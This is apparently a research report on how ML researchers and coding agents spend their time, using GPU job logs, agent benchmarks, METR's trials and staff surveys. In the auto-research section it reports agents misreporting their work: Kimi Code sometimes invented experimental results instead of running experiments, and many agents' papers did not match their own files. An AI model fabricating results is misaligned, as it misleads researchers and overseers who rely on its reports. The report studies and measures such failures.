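Half of the GPU jobs in Shanghai ran for two minutes or less, and fewer than 5% lasted more than a day. The average job at Microsoft in 2017 was nearly 13 times as long as the average job in Shanghai, and about 0.5% of Microsoft's jobs took more than a week.

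On one of Shanghai's two clusters, short evaluation tests made up 93% of jobs but used only 0.8% of GPU time, while huge pretraining runs made up 3% of jobs and used 94%. GPU time is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run, so a six-hour job on 1,024 GPUs counts as 6,144 GPU-hours. The typical experiment therefore depends on whether one counts jobs or GPU-hours, and neither count gives a good estimate of a typical wait, because developers submitted evaluation jobs in large batches and probably didn't watch each one.

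#### Failures and restarts

Programming mistakes usually show up almost immediately. In Shanghai, the most common error was using the wrong type of data, which stopped jobs after a median of about 18 seconds. Missing files stopped them after a median of 24 seconds. If a job had queued for ten minutes, the researcher lost far more time to the queue than to the failed run.

Some faults take much longer to appear than others. Jeon and colleagues report that the median time to failure was 35 seconds for syntax errors, three hours for failures to save a checkpoint, and 23 hours for one kind of communication failure between machines. Hardware faults are rare but affect the longest and largest jobs. At Meta, they occurred in 0.2% of jobs, which accounted for 19% of GPU time. One broken part can stop a whole job, so larger jobs are at greater risk. On average, jobs on eight GPUs had one failure per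 48 days of running time, while jobs on about 4,000 GPUs had one per ten hours or so. Kokolis and colleagues project one every 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs.

The number of failures doesn't show how much attention people gave them. Running out of ordinary memory caused 12,076 failures at Microsoft, but these came from only 2,803 jobs and 65 users. Many of the failures probably happened during automatic retries that nobody watched.

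Restart times also don't show how long anyone spent working on a failure. The Shanghai logs include 54 failures of the links between GPUs. The median time to restart was 12 seconds, but the average was 96 minutes, so a few restarts must have taken many hours. An engineer may have been looking for the broken part during those hours, or sleeping. In early 2023 the laboratory's developers took turns being on call and restarted interrupted pretraining by hand, sometimes at night. They later built a system that diagnoses faults and restarts jobs. They estimate, without a rigorous test, that it reduced manual intervention by about 90%.

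#### Cancelled and completed jobs

Cancelled jobs made up only about 7% of Shanghai's total but used over 60% of its GPU time. At Microsoft they used 38%. Some of this was waste, as when a job stalled without an error message and kept its GPUs until somebody noticed. But users also cancelled runs as a research decision, because the settings were clearly bad, the model was already good enough, or its error had suddenly jumped and they wanted to adjust something. In such cases they may have learned what they wanted to know before the run finished.

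A researcher can often tell how a training job will turn out before it finishes. Jeon and colleagues had usable training records for about 2,500 jobs. Of the successful ones, around 75% came within 0.1% of their lowest error after 40% of their passes through the training data. Her wait can therefore be shorter than the job, although a difference of 0.1% might matter if she is comparing two very similar methods.

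Completed jobs can also be useless. In one run of *VibeTraining-Bench*, the test in which agents improve AI systems, an agent intended to continue training an existing model but gave the training program the wrong folder. Training started from random numbers instead, and the resulting model solved none of 50 test problems. A scheduler would normally record such a job as a success.

#### Logs from before coding agents

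All three sets of logs date from 2017 to 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and are best treated as historical evidence. Larger jobs probably still fail more often, because they have more parts that can break. Each failure probably takes less human work now, since agents like those used to build Atria Dawn can debug a failed run in the middle of the night. Agents also make experiments easier to write, which could lengthen the queues. The logs are too old to show how far these changes offset each other.

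### Why job hours are not researcher hours

A hypothetical researcher works from 9:00 to 18:00 and has four six-hour jobs to run. There is no queue, launching a job and reading its result take no time, and she has nothing else to do while she waits.

If the jobs are independent and there are enough GPUs, she can start all four at 9:00. They finish together at 15:00, and she has been blocked for six hours.

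If each job depends on the result of the last, she starts the first at 9:00 and the second at 15:00. The second finishes at 21:00, when she is at home. She runs the third and fourth jobs on the same schedule the next day and reads the final result at 9:00 on the third day. She has been blocked for two whole working days, or 18 hours.

| How the jobs run | Job hours | Elapsed time until she reads the last result | Blocked time |
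|---|---|---|---|
| Together, starting at 9:00 | 24 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Together, starting at 18:00 | 24 | 15 hours | 0 |
| In sequence; she starts each one | 24 | 48 hours | 18 hours |
| In sequence; an agent reads each result and starts the next | 24 | 24 hours | 9 hours |

Every row has 24 job hours, but blocked time ranges from 0 to 18 hours. With a second project to fill the gaps, blocked time would be zero in all four cases.

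In the last row, the agent halves both the elapsed time and the blocked time without making any job faster. All the time saved comes from the nights, when no new job would otherwise have started until she returned. This saving depends on the agent choosing the next experiment as well as she would have. If it misreads the first result, it could run three useless jobs overnight.

A delay can also add no blocked time if the work still finishes overnight. Suppose each job in the third row waited three hours in a queue before starting. The first would finish at 18:00, just in time for her to start the second before going home, and the second would finish at 3:00. She would still read the final result at 9:00 on the third day, after the same 18 hours of blocked time. If she submitted all four jobs at 9:00 to run in parallel, however, a three-hour queue would raise her blocked time from six hours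 to nine.

The same problem affects the JetBrains survey's figure of up to 20 hours a week spent training models. Someone who starts a six-hour job on each of three evenings could honestly answer 18 hours, although she may have spent only a few minutes launching and checking them.

A two-minute wait is too short to make progress on another project, and a researcher who switches tasks has to remember where she was when she returns. A morning of short test runs could therefore disrupt her concentration more than a long overnight run, even though a scheduler would record far fewer job hours for the morning.

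### How AI agents divide elapsed time

An AI agent working alone keeps a fairly complete record of what it does, so its time is easier to study than a person's. VibeTraining-Bench gave six agents the same small language model and asked them to improve it on five kinds of task. Each run had eight GPUs to itself and a limit of 16 or 24 hours. The agents could change the training data and the training method, and on two tasks they could also change the software through which the model acts. They could submit attempts for grading as often as they liked, but grading used up part of their time.

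The benchmark's developers sorted each agent's activity log into categories. The table adds the time agents spent waiting for training runs to the time they spent submitting and grading attempts.

| Task for the model | Time limit | Waiting and grading, share of elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 16 hours | 76–91% |
| Conversations that require tools (τ³-Bench) | 16 hours | 69–92% |
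| Tasks with many different tools (Toolathlon) | 16 hours | 66% for GPT-6-Astra, 88% for Kimi-K3 |
| Repairing software | 24 hours | 63–88%, from five runs |
| Working in a computer terminal | 24 hours | 35–95%, from five runs |

The 35% figure is probably too low, because 36% of the elapsed time in that run, by GPT-6-Astra, was not assigned to any category. If the agent was waiting for all of that time, the true share was about 71%, close to the lower figures for the other tasks. The waiting category also misses some training in every run, because the developers counted any stretch that combined training with another activity as the other activity. Two of the 30 runs had no usable times.

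In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader job. Each agent received a computer science topic, chose its own question, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Three agents each made three attempts at 13 topics, producing 117 papers. The agents spent 67–83% of the elapsed time on experiments and only 3–8% on revising their own work. The third column of the table applies the range for experiments to each agent's average total time.

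| Agent | Hours per paper | Hours on experiments | Papers that didn't match the agent's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 13.0 | 8.7–10.8 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 6.8 | 4.6–5.6 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.1 | 2.7–3.4 | 77% |

These hours can't be compared directly with the waiting times in VibeTraining-Bench, because the experiment stage also included planning the experiments and writing and fixing the code. A shorter time also doesn't mean that an agent was more efficient. Kimi Code sometimes invented results instead of running the experiment, and Zhang and colleagues link its short runs to this. Some of Claude Code's papers took more than 40 hours because the agent kept revising its experiments. The models are now several generations old, and Zhang and colleagues judged none of the papers good enough for a leading conference.

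### Comparing agents with people

Agents can spend a larger share of a project waiting than human researchers do because they finish the other work faster, so the high shares for agents don't mean that waiting takes up most of a human researcher's week. Suppose a project needs ten hours of training. An agent that does all the other work in two hours spends 83% of the project waiting. A person who needs 30 hours for the other work would spend 25% of the project waiting, even if she did nothing else during training. If the runs took place at night, she would lose no working time.

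The agents' figures are more useful for showing what still takes time once coding is fast. In VibeTraining-Bench, training and grading often took more than two-thirds of the elapsed time, and a faster programmer could not have shortened that much without choosing fewer or smaller runs. Forethought's interviewees already saw running time as the main constraint on large experiments. With an agent writing the code, it may become the main constraint on fairly small ones too. How much that would limit the overall speed-up depends on how many experiments are needed and how many can run at once.

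Several features of the tests make the agents' waiting unlike a person's. VibeTraining-Bench told agents to keep their processes in the foreground, a rule people rarely work under, and this encouraged them to wait for a run instead of doing something else during it. The agents had no second project, no colleagues to help and no meetings to attend. They also had their GPUs to themselves, so their figures don't include time spent in the queues that researchers face on a shared cluster. Because they had a fixed number of hours, they could fill spare time with longer training, which would raise the share of time they spent waiting.

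Waiting also takes up part of a researcher's working day, whereas an idle agent uses hardly any computing power of its own, though the training run it is waiting for may use a lot. A company might therefore accept an agent that waits for 90% of its elapsed time, but it would probably give a researcher in that position a second project.

To measure how long its researchers are blocked, a company would have to match its cluster logs with records of what each person did while her jobs ran. If she was editing code for another project, the job wasn't blocking her. If her computer shows no activity, she may have been blocked or working away from the screen.

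## Screen recordings and automatic time tracking

A recording of a researcher's screen would show whether she was editing code, reading or doing nothing while her job ran. Nobody seems to have published a study of such recordings from machine learning researchers. The closest substitute is a 2025 trial with software developers, who believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Software can now sort screen activity automatically, which would make it practical to follow many more people. A larger sample matters because even a perfect record of ten researchers' weeks gives only a rough estimate for researchers in general.

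### METR's trial with 16 developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers on their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, from open-source projects they helped maintain. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

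The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long they had actively worked on each, excluding days spent waiting for a colleague to review the code.

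The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. Part of this gap was bad luck with the coin flips, because the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

Here T is the time a task took, F is the forecast of that time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not. For two tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without. The estimated ratio was 1.19, so AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

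*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that AI increased the developers' total hours by 24%. The 19% figure is also right, but it is based on the logarithms of task times, so a doubling from 20 to 40 minutes counts as much as a doubling from two hours to four. Total hours depend mostly on the long tasks, and are probably the more useful measure of working time. The reanalysis also uses a method better suited to a sample of only 16 people, which gives the 19% figure an interval of −0.2% to 42%, just wide enough to include no effect.

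### Labelling the recordings

The developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. METR hired people with programming skills to watch 128 of the recordings, which totaled 143 hours, or 29% of the hours in the trial. They labeled what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds, using 27 detailed labels in eight groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Coding | Writing or editing code |
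| Testing and debugging | Running tests; reproducing a bug |
| Reading and searching | Reading existing code or documentation |
| Managing versions and tools | Saving changes to the project's history; setting up the editor |
| Prompting AI | Writing a request |
| Waiting for AI | Waiting for code or an answer |
| Reviewing AI output | Reading suggestions; cleaning up code the AI wrote |
| Idle and other | Stepping away; watching an unrelated video |

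Becker and colleagues then dropped recordings in which the developer had cheated, that were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours, and 44 of them showed tasks where AI was allowed.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time on both coding and reading and searching, and they were idle for somewhat more of it. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for the AI, or roughly six minutes and three minutes of the average recording, which lasted 68 minutes.

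According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, developers spent fewer minutes on coding, research and testing, but the extra time they spent on the AI cancelled out the reduction. A smaller share of the time wouldn't be enough to show that the minutes fell, because an activity's share can shrink while its minutes rise if the whole task takes longer. For example, if coding fell from 30% of a 100-minute task to 27% of a 119-minute one, it would have risen from 30 minutes to 32.

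The labelling rules affect these shares. If a developer wrote code for more than half of a stretch, the whole stretch counted as coding, and labellers were to count reading separately only if it lasted about 30 seconds or more, so the coding share includes many short glances at other code. Labellers used a "thinking" label when a developer was at the computer and seemed to be working out what to do next, but someone staring at a still screen may equally be thinking about something other than work.

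METR also labelled the shorter recordings first, and many developers didn't record the small changes they made after a review. The shares therefore describe short tasks better than long ones. The shares also leave out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which are part of these developers' normal work, so they don't show how the developers divide a working week.

At least 40 of the 246 tasks came from machine learning projects, including scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers, two libraries that many researchers use. Maintaining such a library is fairly similar to some of a research engineer's work, but much less like the work of someone who trains models and has to decide what to do during an overnight run.

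### Believed and measured time

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they believed it took 80 minutes with AI (a speed-up factor of 1.25), when it actually took about 119 (a factor of 0.84). Outsiders' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut in time and machine learning experts predicting 38%.

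The developers in the trial didn't notice that they were slower with AI, but the hours they reported were good enough to show it. Becker and colleagues calculated the 19% slowdown from those hours. When they used the length of the screen recordings instead, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported hours for the same tasks. This is only a partial check, because an error of the same proportion with and without AI would not change the estimated slowdown, and developers may have looked up the length of the recording before reporting their time.

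The developers misjudged how their speed with AI compared with their speed without it. Reporting how long a task took only requires remembering or writing down what happened, but estimating how much time AI saved also requires imagining the same task without it, since nobody in the trial did the same task twice. The developers gave their final estimates between a day and about six weeks after finishing their last task. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster, although others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

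A survey that asks researchers how many hours they spent coding last week is therefore more reliable than one that asks how many hours AI saved them. But reported savings shouldn't all be corrected by the same factor. The error in the trial was a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80), and it came from 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well. These developers were too optimistic about how much AI would help, but they had some sense of where it would help more. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of a third or more, and it slowed them down most where they had expected to save the least.

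### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these data unreliable for measuring how AI affects productivity and thinks the true gain is probably larger.

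The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

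Holding back a single task like this can hide almost the whole effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If she leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and the trial shows no speed-up.

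Some developers also failed to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or produced work of a different quality, such as code with more tests. Their times with and without AI are then for different work.

Coding agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. In the first trial, developers mostly waited seconds or a few minutes for the AI. With agents, they would often start one on a task and work on something else until it finished. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, which then works for 50 minutes while she does another task, she could report either ten minutes or an hour for the first task. If she ran two agents side by side and reported the full hour for each, her reports would add up to two hours for one hour of work. A screen recording doesn't show which figure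 is right, because the window in front of her may not be the one she is waiting for.

Asking people to report only attended time would remove the double counting, but they would have to keep track of many short visits to each task. METR's plans include shorter and more intensive experiments, experiments in which a person uses AI for all tasks or none, and questionnaires combined with studies of how people spend their time. METR (2026) has also tried estimating time savings from transcripts of agents' work.

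### The rest of a developer's week

METR's recordings start when a developer begins a task and stop when she finishes, so they leave out most of the work developers do besides programming. The Microsoft survey in *Time Warp* covers the whole week but relies on self-reports. It went to 6,000 randomly chosen developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024, none of them managers, and 484 (8%) completed it. Respondents divided their hours among 16 activities and then said how they would divide an ideal week.

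Developers spent about 11% of their week coding and would spend 20% in their ideal week. Time spent designing new systems would rise from about 6% to 15%. They wanted to spend less time on meetings, debugging, customer support, and security and compliance.

The survey's published shares are probably medians rather than averages. The five largest, from communication and meetings at 12% down to reviewing code at 5%, add up to only 43%. To fill the week, the other eleven activities would have to average just over 5% each, more than the smallest of the top five. Medians can add up to less than 100% because a few people who spend most of their time on one activity raise its average a lot but its median hardly at all. For example, Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time, and one developer said that security tasks took up most of the week.

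The survey is also unclear about which week the answers describe. Its methods refer to the last five workdays, but its results refer to a typical week. Frazis and Stewart found that such a change in wording can turn an overestimate of total hours into an underestimate.

Developers' ideal weeks are harder to interpret than their actual ones. Developers said they would like to spend more time on documentation, but it was also the work they most often wanted to automate, mentioned in 82 of 242 written answers. Perhaps they wanted better documentation more than they wanted to write it. Developers who felt very productive had weeks closer to their ideal, but this doesn't show that a closer match made them productive. A broken system, for example, could make a week feel unproductive and also move it further from the ideal.

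Machine learning researchers might also want fewer meetings, but Microsoft's list of activities covers little of their experimental work. It has no entry for launching a training run, analysing a result or reading a paper.

### Software that classifies what is on screen

Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, have proposed using software that classifies what is on researchers' screens to collect similar data at AI companies. They nickname the idea "AI-powered Toggl", after a commercial time tracker. The software would remove the need for people to watch the recordings, which METR's labellers did for 143 hours.

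Eight of the proposed categories cover research itself:

- writing and debugging code
- designing experiments and forming hypotheses
- running and monitoring experiments
- analysing results
- reading papers
- designing systems
- meetings
- setting up infrastructure and tools

The other three cover working with AI, including reviewing its output. A company would report the average and median share of time for each activity and follow them over the years. It should report both because they can differ widely. For example, if 40% of researchers spend half their week monitoring runs and the rest never do it, the average is 20% and the median is zero.

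#### Uses

Chan and colleagues argue that a shift in time from the eight research activities to the three AI ones would be strong evidence that AI was automating research. Such a shift would show that researchers were handing work over to AI, but not that the research was going faster, since METR's developers also moved time from coding to prompting and reviewing, and their tasks took longer.

The same records would show how much time people spend checking AI systems' work. Chan and colleagues see this as one of the more feasible ways for a company to track its oversight of AI. A fall in checking time while agents write more code would be a warning sign. Steady checking time would offer only limited reassurance, because a researcher can have an agent's code on screen for an hour without reading it carefully.

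#### Classification errors

The same screen can appear during different activities. When the researcher with the data filter reads web pages that her filter removed, she may be checking an agent's code, analysing a result or deciding what her hypothesis covers. Software would have to guess which activity it was from what she did before and after.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly overstate a rare activity. Suppose researchers spend 5% of their time designing experiments. The software recognises 80% of this time and wrongly assigns 5% of everything else to the same category. It would then report

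0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%

Recording more hours wouldn't help, because the error is the same in every hour. If the true share later fell to 2%, the software would report 6.5%. It would get both levels wrong but capture most of the change, so this kind of classifier is better at following trends than measuring levels. But the trend is only meaningful if the classifier stays the same. A better version could make an activity appear to grow or shrink overnight, much as Google's measured review time jumped when its logs began to cover more of it. A company could estimate the errors by having people label a random sample of recordings, as METR did.

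Simpler automatic logs avoid some of this guesswork but may not measure time at all. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares logs from developers' coding tools with a survey, in which 56.5% of respondents said AI had reduced the time they spent coding and 14.5% said it had increased it. In the logs, the number of characters AI users typed grew by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for developers who didn't use AI. These results are compatible, since people can type more in less time, but researchers can't calculate the share of time spent coding from character counts.

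#### Time away from the screen

Screen recordings and automatic trackers miss work done away from the screen, such as thinking through a problem on a walk, so they overstate the share of working time spent on each on-screen activity. If a researcher works 45 hours a week, 30 of them at a screen, and spends 15 hours coding, coding takes a third of her working time but half of her recorded time. Calendar entries could fill in some of the missing meetings, but probably not the walk or a conversation in the corridor.

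Chan and colleagues add that the software can't detect mental effort. Half an hour checking an agent's subtle claim may be more tiring than two hours of routine coding. They also warn that the share of time spent on each task can shift because a company has changed its priorities, even if what AI does stays the same.

#### Privacy

The developers in METR's trial were volunteers who could leave, and they knew that only METR's staff, its labellers and possibly private AI models would see the recordings. An employee would find it harder to refuse to be recorded. A researcher's screen may show private messages, a job application or a colleague's salary, as well as the company's unpublished research. Chan and colleagues also note that detailed figures could reveal a company's strategy or weaknesses to competitors.

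Tracking software could limit the intrusion by classifying the screen on the researcher's own computer, deleting the images and sending only weekly totals. The company could then publish averages for large groups, since an average for a team of three might reveal too much about each person. But once the images are gone, nobody can check whether the software labelled them correctly. Keeping a small sample of images from researchers who agree to it would be a reasonable compromise, although those researchers may work differently from the rest.

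### Random prompts as a cheaper design

A company could use experience sampling instead of recording screens. For example, ten researchers might each answer six randomly timed prompts a day for four working weeks, or 120 prompts each. At 15 seconds a prompt, this would take each researcher half an hour in total. Prompts sent to a phone could also reach researchers who are thinking away from their desks.

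The sampling error is easy to calculate if the answers are independent. Take an activity with a true share p of 20%, and count each answer as 1 if the researcher is doing it and 0 if not. The variance of one answer is

σ² = p(1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

There are 10 × 120 = 1,200 answers, so the standard error of their average is

√(0.16 / 1,200) ≈ 0.0115

or about 1.2 percentage points. An estimate of 20% would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 22%.

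But answers from one person resemble each other. Someone who manages a team will keep answering "meeting", while someone who looks after a cluster may hardly ever do so. Let ρ be the correlation between any two answers from the same person, and let each of n people give m answers. The variance of one person's total is the sum of m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average, and dividing by n gives the variance of the average over all n people:

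Var = (σ² / nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1 and m = 120, the expression in square brackets is 1 + 119 × 0.1 = 12.9. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this, about 3.6, which raises it to 4.1 points. The 1,200 answers give an estimate about as precise as 93 independent answers would. Because the sample has only ten people, the 95% interval is also a little wider than usual, from about 11% to 29%.

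A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation between people of √(0.1 × 0.16), or about 13 points, which is a realistic amount of variation. The American professors in Myers and colleagues' survey spent an average of 39% of their time on research, with a standard deviation of 20 points. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, which would raise the standard error in the example to 5.3 points.

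More prompts for the same ten people would barely help. The table keeps ρ at 0.1.

| Researchers | Prompts each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | Continuous recording | Not applicable | 4.0 points |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 2.3 points |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 1.6 points |

Software that perfectly recorded every minute of ten researchers' weeks would therefore reduce the error by only a tenth of a point. Spreading the same 1,200 prompts over 120 people would cut the error by more than half. Recordings are better, though, for studying short events, such as how long someone reads an agent's code before accepting it, which can't be measured with ten prompts per person.

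The larger error applies when the ten people are a sample of a wider group. If they are the whole team and the company only wants to know about them, the differences between them add no uncertainty, and the standard error is about 1.1 points. If the same ten people answer again a year later, their lasting differences largely cancel out, and the standard error of the change is about 1.5 points. A small team can therefore track its own time shares fairly well, even though it is a poor sample of the field.

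These standard errors don't include the effect of unanswered prompts. If meetings take 20% of everyone's time, 24 of each person's 120 prompts arrive during one. If people answer half of those and all of the others, only 12 of each person's 108 answers, or 11%, come from meetings. This error of nine percentage points is more than twice the standard error for ten people, and surveying more people wouldn't correct it. Checking the times of the unanswered prompts against people's calendars would recover many of the missing meetings.

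## Surveys and logs of research staff who use AI tools

The closest evidence on how researchers who work with coding agents spend their time comes from surveys of staff at AI companies and research groups, and from logs of the agents they use. Most of it suggests that people now write less code themselves and spend more time instructing agents and checking the results, but none of it gives a reliable number of hours for either. No study seems to have asked these researchers at random times what they were doing.

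### Anthropic's study of its own staff

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Huang, Seethor and colleagues (2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code from February and August 2025. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and felt 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that a year earlier the figures had been 28% and 20%.

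Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude (55% of respondents), followed by understanding existing code (42%) and writing new features (37%). Respondents used Claude less for high-level design and planning, which they preferred to do themselves.

Respondents also reported how Claude had changed the time they spent on each kind of task and the amount they produced. For almost every kind, time fell slightly on balance and output rose by more. Output can rise while time falls only slightly because a category such as debugging covers many separate tasks. Suppose a researcher used to fix five bugs a week in ten hours and now fixes nine in nine hours. She fixes each bug twice as fast but spends only one hour less per week on debugging.

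Time spent fell slightly on average, but respondents' experiences varied widely. Many said that Claude saved them a lot of time, while others said they spent significantly more. Some of those who spent more had to debug and clean up Claude's code, or found it hard to understand code they hadn't written. Others had chosen to do more, such as testing more thoroughly or persisting with problems they would once have abandoned.

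Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it, such as interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. If Claude was involved in 59% of their work, this new work made up roughly 16% of the total. In the transcripts of Claude's pretraining team, more than half of the use was for building new features, and much of that was running extra experiments.

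More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They tended to hand over tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to check, such as throwaway research code. The study's only figure for reviewing comes from one person, who estimated that their job had shifted "70%+" towards reviewing and revising code rather than writing it.

The transcripts show agents working for longer without help. Between February and August, the average longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People may still have spent more time supervising if they used agents more. A researcher who went from 100 transcripts a month to 200 would send 820 messages instead of 620, and might have more to read before each one. Huang and colleagues' sampling method can show changes in the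 mix of work but not in its amount.

The sample probably overrepresents people with strong opinions about Claude. Sixty-eight respondents answered posts on Slack, the company's chat system, and the other 64 were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly. Answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents' employer sells the product. But according to company records, engineers completed 67% more code changes per day after adopting Claude Code. That roughly fits the reported gain, although the changes may have become smaller.

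### What Anthropic's questionnaire asked

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for this study, has 24 questions. The ones about time and output use the same list of eleven tasks:

- implementing new features
- debugging
- refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does)
- data science, such as plotting results
- front-end development
- understanding code
- testing
- documentation
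- infrastructure
- learning, such as a new programming language
- high-level design and planning

Almost all of these are parts of software development. The list omits meetings, reading papers, monitoring training runs and waiting for them to finish, so a researcher could spend half her week on these activities and the answers about time would not show it.

Respondents to the questionnaire also rate only how their time has changed, on a scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase". Someone whose debugging fell from 20 hours a week to 10 would probably give the same answer as someone whose debugging fell from two hours to one. The only question about how people divide their time is about the split between agents and chatbots.

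If staff still work the same hours but spend less time on nearly all of these tasks, they must spend the saved time on something else. Huang and colleagues suggest more engineering, other work, dealing with Claude and reviewing its output, or life outside work, but say they can't tell which from their data. The questionnaire has no instructions on where to count time spent supervising Claude, so a researcher who spends an hour checking a feature that Claude wrote could count it as implementing features, as testing, or as none of the eleven tasks.

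Other wording in the survey makes the percentages less precise than they look. Respondents chose a band, such as 0–20% or 20–40%, for the share of their Claude-assisted work that was new. If Huang and colleagues averaged the midpoints of these bands, as seems likely, a person with no new work counted as 10%, and the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. The question about output gives "plots made per unit of time" as an example of volume. A researcher who makes the same ten plots in half the time could report both less time and more output, which would count one gain twice.

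Huang and colleagues asked respondents whether their role was more research or engineering, but they don't report the results separately for the two groups. Even the changes in time spent describe a mixture of both.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), other researchers (71), and founders and managers (48). The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on which of three questions about value METR used.

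METR defines speed as how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. In one of its questions about value, it asks how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The answers about speed and value can differ a lot when AI greatly shortens an unimportant task. In METR's example, someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours at all, the week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, a speed-up of 3.9. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is barely more valuable than it would have been without AI.

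METR found participants through the code-sharing site GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that this is because they know how much developers overrated AI in its 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

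The survey also asked people how they divide their working time among activities and how much they use AI for each. The answers could have provided the first table of time shares for people who work with agents. METR lists these answers among the data it didn't have the capacity to analyse, and doesn't seem to have published them since.

Many of these answers would be hard to use. Respondents seem to have given a range for each activity, since METR checked the data by adding up the lower ends and flagging totals of 150% or more. Totals this high were by far the most common flaw in the survey. A person who says that coding, prompting, reviewing and meetings each take at least 40% of the week reaches 160%. Careful respondents could also reach such totals, since someone who instructs an agent during a meeting is doing two things at once, and prompting an agent to write code could count as both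 prompting and coding.

METR removed only ten people for poor data, and only people with more than five penalty points were removed. An impossible total added one point, or two if it reached 300%. This rule is reasonable for a survey about productivity, but most of the impossible allocations are probably still in the data. Kaggle avoided the problem in 2018 by requiring answers to add up to 100%. METR could rescale its answers to 100%, but this wouldn't correct the shares, because people exaggerate some activities more than others.

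### Attended time in agents' transcripts

In another study, METR estimated how long seven of its technical staff had worked with Claude Code, using 5,305 transcripts from January 2026. It divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message. METR counted a window only once even if the person wrote to several agents in it, which avoids the double counting that made developers' reports unreliable in METR's second trial.

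The ten-minute windows are a rough measure of attended time. If they start on the hour, a researcher who sends quick messages at 9:09 and 9:11 gets credit for 20 minutes after perhaps two minutes of work. She also gets credit for 20 minutes if she sends a message at 9:02, reads the result for half an hour and replies at 9:32.

The table shows each person's results. The monthly hours are the daily average multiplied by the number of days the person used Claude Code.

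| Person | Hours per active day | Active days | Hours in the month | Average agents running at once | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 26 | 294 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 4.1 | 19 | 77 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| C | 3.9 | 18 | 70 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| D | 2.0 | 11 | 22 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| E | 3.0 | 20 | 60 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| F | 3.2 | 20 | 64 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
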